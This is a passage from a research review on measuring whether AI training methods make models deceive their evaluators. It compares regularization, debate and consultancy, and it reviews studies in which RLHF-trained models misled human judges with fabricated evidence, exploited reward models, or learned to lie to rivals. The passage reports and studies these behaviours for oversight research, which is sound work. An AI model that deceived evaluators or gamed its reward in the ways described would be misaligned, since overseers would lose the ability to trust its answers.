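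The opposing view is that this protection lasts only until developers train harder. Cundy and Gleave question whether their level of regularization is practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models use increasingly low KL coefficients. They also cite evidence that on-policy algorithms such as GRPO consistently outperform off-policy ones, which gives developers a reason to abandon DPO. It is unknown how much the safeguard reduces usefulness, because DolusChat can't measure this.

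Larger models could make the problem worse because they may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In the follow-up, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly at detection rates up to 80 per cent, but larger trained policies tended to be more honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger models' reference policies, which lied less. A strong KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference, so its value as a safeguard depends on how honest the reference is.

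The answer may differ between the two recommendations. Strong regularization protects by weakening optimization, so its protection disappears when developers lower the coefficient far enough. If DPO is safer because its answers are fixed, longer training need not make the model deceptive, but collecting new answers from it and training again might. Long DPO runs with weak regularization would help show whether the fixed answers or too little optimization kept deception low. At detection rates of 57 and 70 per cent, a policy limited by its stored answers should level off at about 43 and 30 per cent deception. If deception kept climbing well past those levels, the low rates in the original experiment were probably due to too little optimization.

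## Debate and consultancy as persuasion gets stronger

The comparison of GRPO with DPO did not control for optimization strength. Researchers who study debate have deliberately varied it by making models more persuasive, then measured how often a judge reaches the right answer. They usually compare debate with a simpler protocol called consultancy.

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer the experimenters assign it, and a judge with less information decides whether to accept that answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge chooses between them. A consultant can leave out inconvenient evidence that an opponent in a debate would benefit from presenting.

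Every wrong verdict in a debate counts as evaluator deception, because the judge has accepted a false answer that one of the models argued for. In consultancy the judge can also err by rejecting a consultant who is right. If the judge accepts a share a of the correct consultants and a share b of the incorrect ones, then

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

acceptance rate = (a + b) / 2

Only b measures deception. If b rises and a rises equally, accuracy stays the same although the judge is fooled more often.

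### Selecting more persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, gave the first clear result. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the debaters and consultants could read but the judges could not. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Each transcript had three rounds. Consultants could write up to 300 words per argument and each debater up to 150, so the judge read about the same amount under both protocols.

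The researchers varied persuasive skill in two ways. With best-of-n, a model wrote n versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, picked the one it judged most convincing. With critique-and-refinement, another model wrote up to 16 criticisms of an argument, and the debater revised the argument using the most helpful criticism. They applied these methods to four language models, with n between 1 and 32, which produced 20 debaters of different skill.

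Judge accuracy rose with the skill of the debaters and fell with the skill of the consultants. With GPT-4-Turbo arguing at n = 16, the accuracies were:

| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human judges' mistakes suggest why the trends differ. In 67 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, a fault that better selection can reduce. In 74 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from an incorrect consultant, and making that consultant more persuasive does not help the judge.

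The gap between the two curves widens with skill, so a single comparison at low skill would understate the difference. For example, if the model judge's accuracy at n = 1 were 70 per cent in debate and 60 per cent in consultancy, the gap would be 10 points, compared with 22 at n = 16.

Stronger selection accounts for only part of the increase in skill. Khan and colleagues found that the underlying language model affected a debater's persuasiveness most, so part of the trend reflects differences between models. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, from 0.4 at n = 1 to 0.8 at higher n, and to 1.0 for debaters at n = 32. Best-of-16 therefore selected from a different distribution of arguments than n = 1 did. GPT-4-Turbo's skill stopped improving beyond n = 16, and the researchers suspect that the last temperature increase was the cause.

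GPT-4-Turbo was both the selector and the main judge. When GPT-4-Base selected the arguments instead, GPT-4-Turbo's judging accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with skill. But the upward trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although neither model had selected the arguments.

### Two scales of persuasive skill

A consultant's skill is its acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the judge believes it. A debater's skill is an Elo rating, based on its results against other debaters when each argues both sides. The expected win rate of a debater with rating E₁ against one with rating E₂ is

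1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 without selection to zero. GPT-4-Turbo at n = 16 was rated 141, which implies that it would win 69 per cent of its debates against that baseline. A consultant that the judge accepts 69 per cent of the time may not have been optimized to the same degree, because its acceptance rate depends on how trusting the judge is, while the debater's win rate depends on how good its opponent is.

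The consultant's acceptance rate also limits the judge's accuracy. When the rate exceeds 50 per cent, the two formulas above imply that accuracy can be at most 150 per cent minus the acceptance rate. A judge that accepts the consultant's answer 90 per cent of the time can be at most 60 per cent accurate, and one that always accepts it is 50 per cent accurate. Consultancy must therefore fail if persuasion becomes strong enough, whatever the arguments are like. The researchers added this end point to their data when they fitted a line to the consultancy results, which helps pull the line downwards.

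Debate has no such ceiling, because one of the two debaters always loses. To measure accuracy, the researchers had copies of the same model debate each other. They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct side and the incorrect side, and accuracy depends only on the difference between the two. A difference of 200 points corresponds to 76 per cent accuracy. If optimization added 100 points to both ratings, the debater would win more matches against other models, but the judge would be no more accurate. In this experiment, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with overall skill, but the scoring method did not guarantee that.

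Ratings from model judges may not apply to human judges. The researchers gave human judges debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 at n = 4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo at n = 16 (rated −60). The judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected, but their accuracy was nearly the same for both weaker models, despite the 139-point gap in ratings.

Matching debate and consultancy on n is more defensible than matching them on win rate, because each argument is then the best of the same number of draws and has the same upper bound on its KL divergence from unselected arguments. Equal n still doesn't guarantee equal persuasion, because the candidate arguments may differ more from one another in one protocol than in the other.

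### Training the persuaders

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used training instead of selection. They had doubts about the earlier result because the link between skill and accuracy was unclear among the strongest debaters, and because the GPT-4-Turbo judge had accepted the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time. An overly agreeable judge could make consultancy look worse than necessary, so they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to make it better calibrated and less agreeable.

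The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Arnesen and colleagues first trained them on existing transcripts with supervised learning, then ran two rounds of a modified DPO. In debate training, the model argued against a copy of itself and wrote two versions of each speech for one side. The debate continued separately from each version. Each version's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, and training never used the correct answers.

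They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, all using the same trained consultant:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately; the two verdicts are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
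| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, including replies | 77% |

Double consultancy separates the benefit of seeing both sides from the benefit of having opponents. Seeing both sides accounts for 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate. The other 2 points combine the effects of replies and of training against an opponent. Replies probably contributed little, because judges were just as accurate after single-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. Much of the 22-point gap that Khan and colleagues found with model judges may also come from showing the judge both sides.

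The training runs differed in optimization strength even though they shared a starting model, a judge and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5. The researchers multiplied the judge's confidence by 7 for debate and by 10 for consultancy before converting it into preferences. If we ignore a small supervised term in the objective, the ideal policy multiplies a speech's original probability by e^(14c) in debate and e^(20c) in consultancy, where c is the judge's confidence. A speech that raises this confidence by 10 percentage points becomes 4.1 times as likely, relative to its alternative, in debate and 7.4 times as likely in consultancy. The second round of debate training also used a lower learning rate. The researchers chose these settings through brief searches, and their main results plot accuracy against win rate, not KL divergence.

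Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. It raised persuasiveness far more. The final debater beat the starting one in 82.5 per cent of debates, a gain of about 270 Elo points. If accuracy rose from 75 to 79 per cent, the correct side's advantage grew by only about 40 Elo points. Most of the added skill must therefore have helped both sides, making arguments for wrong answers more persuasive too.

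Consultancy training had no clear effect on accuracy, but it probably increased deception. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36 per cent of the time before training and about 50 per cent afterwards. If accuracy was 68 per cent at both points, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 18 to 32 per cent for consultants arguing for the wrong answer and from 54 to 68 per cent for those arguing for the right one, so the effects on accuracy cancelled out. These consultants never reached the acceptance rates at which accuracy has to fall, so the flat trend is compatible with the decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw with consultants who persuaded their judge almost every time.

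Training also changed the two models' behaviour differently. The debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. Almost everything the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its win rates correlated with the training judge's at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultant had apparently learned partly to exploit the training judge, as a policy does when it overfits a reward model.

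The 4-point gain comes from one model size and one kind of question. Arnesen and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to train Claude for single-turn debates by reinforcement learning did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

### Comparisons at a fixed level of skill

Some later experiments compare protocols without making the persuaders stronger. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Across 448 sessions of each protocol, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4 to 60.0 per cent). Debate's advantage was large among people with mainstream views and not statistically significant among sceptics.

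Averaging all the consultancy sessions hides how much the incorrect consultants misled people. Correct consultants raised the share of people with the right answer from 62 to 84 per cent, while incorrect consultants raised the share with the wrong answer from 39 to 63 per cent. GPT-4o was thus about as persuasive when arguing for wrong answers as for right ones. Rahman and colleagues used it at a single setting in both protocols, so the experiment tests debate and consultancy at only one level of persuasive skill. The results support debate over consultancy for human judges at that level, but they can't show whether the gap would widen with more persuasive models.

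In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol in which two models that disagree about a question look for the source of the disagreement. Neither has to defend its answer, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's. On 620 expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this protocol, 57.0 per cent with double consultancy and 49.2 per cent with debate. But the debaters argued at n = 1, without selection or critiques. If debate improves with skill on these questions as it did on the reading questions, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, though stronger debaters would have to raise judge accuracy by about 13 points to match the collaborative protocol.

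The researchers also varied how persuasive the collaborating models were, which had mixed effects on the models' calibration and led to only limited improvements. The protocol may explain this. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, whether or not it was correct. Persuasion could therefore have little effect on the judge's verdict except by changing which model gave way.

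A narrow range of skill could also hide an effect. Selection matters even at small n. If the selector's scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-4 gains about 1.0 standard deviations and best-of-16 about 1.8. Suppose persuasion changes accuracy by 6 points between n = 1 and n = 16, in proportion to the gain in score. Accuracy would then change by about 3.5 points by n = 4. For that change to be twice its standard error, experimenters would need roughly 1,500 questions at each setting, or somewhat fewer if they reused the same questions. With only 620 questions, a test that stopped at n = 4 would probably miss the change, so finding little change over that range is weak evidence that persuasion has no effect.

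### From selection to stronger training

In experiments on reading questions with checkable quotations, stronger persuasion made judges somewhat more accurate in debate, but left them no more accurate in consultancy or made them worse. Verification seems to matter, since Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell under both protocols when the models could argue but not quote. These results may not extend to other tasks. Arnesen and colleagues cite work in which debate had similar benefits in reading comprehension, but those benefits did not replicate on other kinds of questions.

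Training can also make a persuasive argument common even if it was once so rare that best-of-32 would seldom include it. One known danger is the obfuscated argument, a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest debater cannot give a simple rebuttal. If training produced such arguments, debate accuracy could fall even though it had risen throughout the range that selection covers.

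The self-play experiment does not rule this out, because two rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model are mild optimization. A stronger test would train both debaters and consultants by reinforcement learning, at least until the judge accepts the consultants about 90 per cent of the time. At every checkpoint, experimenters would measure b for the consultants and judge error for the debaters, using human judges whose verdicts played no part in training. Running best-of-n from the same starting model would show whether trained persuaders deceive judges more often than persuaders selected by best-of-n with the same win rate.

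## What matching strength leaves unequal

A comparison between two training runs can be unfair even when both reach the same KL divergence with the same gain in proxy reward. One run's evaluator may have been able to check the answers while the other's could only judge how they sounded, or one run may have started from a more honest model. Such differences can matter a lot. When other researchers changed several conditions of the experiment in which a model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, they got a different result.

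### One method before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks, reading questions from a dataset called QuALITY and programming problems from one called APPS. Their abstract states that training raised the human judges' false positive rate by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are larger:

| Task and proxy reward | Before training | After training | Increase in points | Relative increase |
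|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies.

These increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so each difference has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The judges did not know which model had written an answer, and they worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. On APPS, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's.

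The comparison is between the start and end of training with a single method, so optimization strength differs by design. In the notation used earlier, it estimates D(ordinary, s) − D(ordinary, 0), which is the effect of strength alone. It can't show that another method would have led to less deception of the judges.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing an alternative when they trained on the correct answers instead of the proxy reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy. But they did not match the two runs on strength, and the low rate on QuALITY partly reflects poor explanations. Training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and left judges unsure, and the researchers counted unsure judgments as rejections.

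### What the policy and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that its code cut QuALITY stories off at 482 tokens during training. That was about a tenth of the stories' average length and less than an eighth of the context window of the base model, Llama 2.

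They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question. The text was insufficient in 88.6 per cent of training cases and 86.4 per cent of validation cases. A policy that guessed on these questions and answered the rest perfectly would be right only about 56 or 57 per cent of the time. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because a passage that doesn't settle a question can still contain clues.

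The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. They could learn what a convincing argument looks like, but they couldn't check an argument against the story. The human judges in the final evaluation had the story for three minutes, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these choices, although a table in its appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them.

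Their own trained policies also each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of answers. The starting checkpoint released with the original code already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time. Going from there to 98 per cent B would add less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence through the choice of letter, while going to 98 per cent A would add about 2 nats. Both policies would be right about half the time, so the difference in KL divergence would not reflect a difference in honesty.

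### Running the experiment with the full story

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, whose score rose during training while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, using a base model whose context window could hold it, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also revised the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer, rather than choosing first and then defending its choice.

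A third set-up was an ablation, a run that undoes one change to see what it contributed. It kept the new model and prompts but cut the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Set-up | Accuracy before and after PPO | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with Llama 2 and cut stories | about 52%, then about 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, full stories | 49%, then 72% | No |
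| Llama 3.1, new prompts, cut stories | Little better than chance after training | No |

Access to the story explains most of the gain in accuracy, since cutting it again removed the gain. The hacking did not resume after the same cut, so something else must have stopped it. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text, but their ablation suggests that the new model, the new prompts or both made the difference. They did not test these separately, partly because each run used eight A100 processors for about three days.

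The new prompts may also have given the evaluator some information. They describe a program that marks which quotations match the story, as in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. If those marks remained in the ablation, the reward model could still recognize an invented quotation without seeing the story.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no new false positive rate. They count a run as reward hacking when proxy reward rises and accuracy falls, but accuracy on a two-way choice can't fall far if it starts near chance. A policy that kept guessing but got better at defending its guesses would not count as reward hacking under this definition. The ablation therefore does not show whether people would have accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training.

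Optimization strength was not equal either. The new model required a different learning rate and KL penalty. Chandna and colleagues note that reward scales can't be compared between conditions, so their plots show only that proxy reward rose in each. Scoring all the policies with one fixed evaluator would make the rewards comparable, but the KL divergences would still be measured from different reference policies. Weak optimization can't explain a gain of 23 points in accuracy, though it might explain the lack of hacking in the ablation.

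The evidence from APPS is less affected. The limit cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases, and programs could be at most 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that people find hard to check. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun that experiment.

The December 2025 version of *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that flawed supervision was part of the design, and that they neither prompted nor explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit is not the same as deliberately eliciting the exploitation. They add that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long article.

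That last point has some merit, but a hurried reader can still look up a suspicious quotation, and the reward model could not. The judges in the earlier debate experiments, which the reply cites as a precedent, could at least rely on marked quotations.

People who had the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers after training than before, and the re-examination does not overturn this result. It does weaken the claim that standard training from human feedback causes the increase, because developers who want correct answers would normally let both the policy and the reward model see the story.

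### When honesty can earn a reward

Matching optimization strength can't make up for information an evaluator lacks, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference policy answers questions about stories, each with two possible answers, and is right half the time. It supports 20 per cent of its answers with fabricated evidence, equally often for right and wrong ones. An evaluator without the story finds the fabricated evidence convincing, so it scores those answers 1 and all others 0. An evaluator with the story scores an answer 1 only if it is right and honestly supported.

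| Who sees the story | KL divergence | Right answers | Answers with fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.38 nats | 50% | 60% |
| Policy only | 0.38 nats | 50% | 60% |
| Evaluator only | at most 0.22 nats | 50% | falls towards 0% |
| Both | 0.38 nats | 85% | 6% |

Showing the story to the policy alone changes nothing, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Showing it to the evaluator alone removes the reward for fabrication, but the policy still has to guess. Training can make right answers more common only when both have the story.

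The first and last rows have the same KL divergence, and average proxy reward rises by about 0.4 in both. Matching on either measure would make one method look far more honest than the other, even though the difference comes entirely from what the models could read. Chandna and colleagues changed both models' access together, so nobody has tested the two middle rows on QuALITY.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a more general result about evaluators who see only part of what happened. Training from their feedback favours policies whose behaviour looks best to them. Such policies show deceptive inflation, in which the work seems better than it is, overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or both. Further optimization doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem describes policies that have already maximized this flawed objective.

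An evaluator with more information can reject many answers that a simpler check would accept. *ContextRL* (2026) gave a reward model extra context while training a model that handles images and text. Out of about 230,000 answers, the reward model identified 20,600, or 8.9 per cent, that reached the correct final answer through mistaken reasoning. A run without this context would have rewarded them.

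The same judge can also perform differently with different context. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped judges' stated preferences to see whether they would notice. AI judges missed almost none of the swaps when they could see their earlier reasoning, but over half when that reasoning was removed. Human judges missed 91 per cent. Experimenters therefore have to record what the judge sees, as well as use the same judge model for both methods.

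If a method works by giving the evaluator more information, its designers won't want to remove it. A fair comparison then includes a third run, in which the ordinary method's evaluator gets the same information without the rest of the new method. For debate, double consultancy is a similar control, since its judge also sees arguments for both sides.

### Matching on behaviour

Experimenters can also match models on their behavior. Jayabahu (2026) did this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* to examine an apparent difference between models trained to deceive and models told to deceive. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Some models learned to do this from rewards, while others only received an instruction.

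Jayabahu then fitted a linear probe to each model's activations to recover the secret bit, training it on conversations with allies and testing it on conversations with rivals. A score of 1 means the probe ranked every case correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranked them exactly backwards.

With Llama 3.1, the probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one. The instructed model was also worse at the game, lying to rivals in only 73.5 per cent of trials and answering allies correctly in 90.2 per cent. The difference in probe scores could mean that training to deceive changes how a model represents the truth while an instruction does not, but it could also reflect the difference in performance.

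Jayabahu found eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members always told allies the truth and always deceived rivals. The probe scored 0.000 on all of these models, so the difference in scores disappeared once the models in each pair were matched on how reliably they deceived.

This doesn't prove that reliability caused the original difference, because there was no matched Llama pair and the base model changed along with the behaviour. Jayabahu describes the result as a failure to reproduce the difference, not as proof that the two kinds of model are equivalent. A probe placed three tokens before the answer still showed an average gap of 0.12 between the matched models, in the opposite direction from what would be expected if training hides the truth.

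Two models can also have similar deception rates for different reasons. One reward-trained Llama model told rivals the same value for the secret bit in every trial. That answer was false in 46.5 per cent of trials, so the model might have looked as if it had partly learned to deceive. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the deception rate separately for each true value of the bit.

Comparisons also have to use the same measuring instrument. Two prompts led an instructed model to deceive at almost identical rates, 80.3 and 80.5 per cent, but probes fitted separately for each prompt scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of prompts with similar deception rates, the median gap in probe scores was 0.335 with separately fitted probes. When Jayabahu used one fixed probe, the median gap was 0.025 across the pairs that had scores for it.

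Behavioural matching is useful for studying something other than the matched behaviour, such as whether a detector works equally well on two kinds of deceiver. It can't show whether a method reduces deception, because choosing checkpoints with equal deception rates removes the effect the experimenters wanted to measure.

Researchers can still measure how much optimization each method needs to reach a given deception rate. In the earlier best-of-n comparison of two evaluators, method A reaches 27.1 per cent deception at n = 3, while method B never rises above 26.9. Reading the deception curves this way preserves the difference between the methods as a difference in the optimization strength required.

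Matching on correctness can hide part of an effect. Wen and colleagues' false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out any benefit from making fewer mistakes. Suppose accuracy rises from 49 to 72 per cent, as it did with the full story, while judges accept 70.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 46.7, as in the original experiment. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted then falls from 24 to 20 per cent, even though wrong answers have become more convincing. A study should report both this share and the false positive rate.

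### Other conditions to hold equal

Methods should start from the same base model wherever possible. *Mirage or Method* (Wu et al., 2026) found that many surprising results in reinforcement learning appear only when the model is already well suited to the task, while standard training works in a wider range of cases. If the starting models differ, experimenters need to report how often each one deceived before training, since the same reward could raise one model's deception rate from 5 to 14 per cent and another's from 40 to 67 per cent.

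Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the choice of method. Jayabahu gave the same Llama model two instructions of 178 characters each. One asked it to consider whether it was wise to reveal the value to a rival, and the other told it to give the opposite value to protect the true one. The model deceived rivals in 2.9 per cent of trials with the first and 86.2 per cent with the second. If a new method comes with its own prompt, the experimenters should also test the ordinary model with that prompt.

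Judges need time in proportion to how much they have to read. A judge who reads 240 words a minute can read 720 words in three minutes, or about a fifth of a typical QuALITY story. An argument 100 words longer takes another 25 seconds to read, leaving less time to check the story. A method that teaches a model to write longer arguments could therefore raise the false positive rate without making them more persuasive.

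The choice of judges also affects the result. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for QuALITY and kept 35, removing those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed blindly with the model. A study without this screening would probably find more deception from the same model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Judges also should not know which method or stage of training produced an answer. The raters in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) knew neither the model nor the training step when they checked an AI judge's scores.

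Researchers often tune a new method more carefully than its baseline. Suppose the deception rate varies randomly across settings, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten settings will look almost 8 points better on average than a single setting, even if the method has no advantage. Each method should therefore get the same number of attempts, and the final comparison should use new test questions and new training runs.

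Tuning can also determine whether a model learns the behaviour at all. Two of Jayabahu's reward-trained Llama models had the same base model and task but different step and batch sizes. One learned to deceive rivals every time, while the other always gave them the same answer.

Finally, the rule for choosing a checkpoint has to be the same for every method and fixed in advance. In one of Jayabahu's training runs, the probe's score dropped from 0.828 to 0.372 between checkpoints with deception rates of 95.9 and 96.4 per cent, so a slightly different choice could have changed the conclusion. Choosing by highest proxy reward tends to favour late checkpoints, which may be overoptimized, while choosing by a ground-truth measure can stop training near its best point. If one method uses the first rule and the other uses the second, the comparison partly measures the value of having ground truth.
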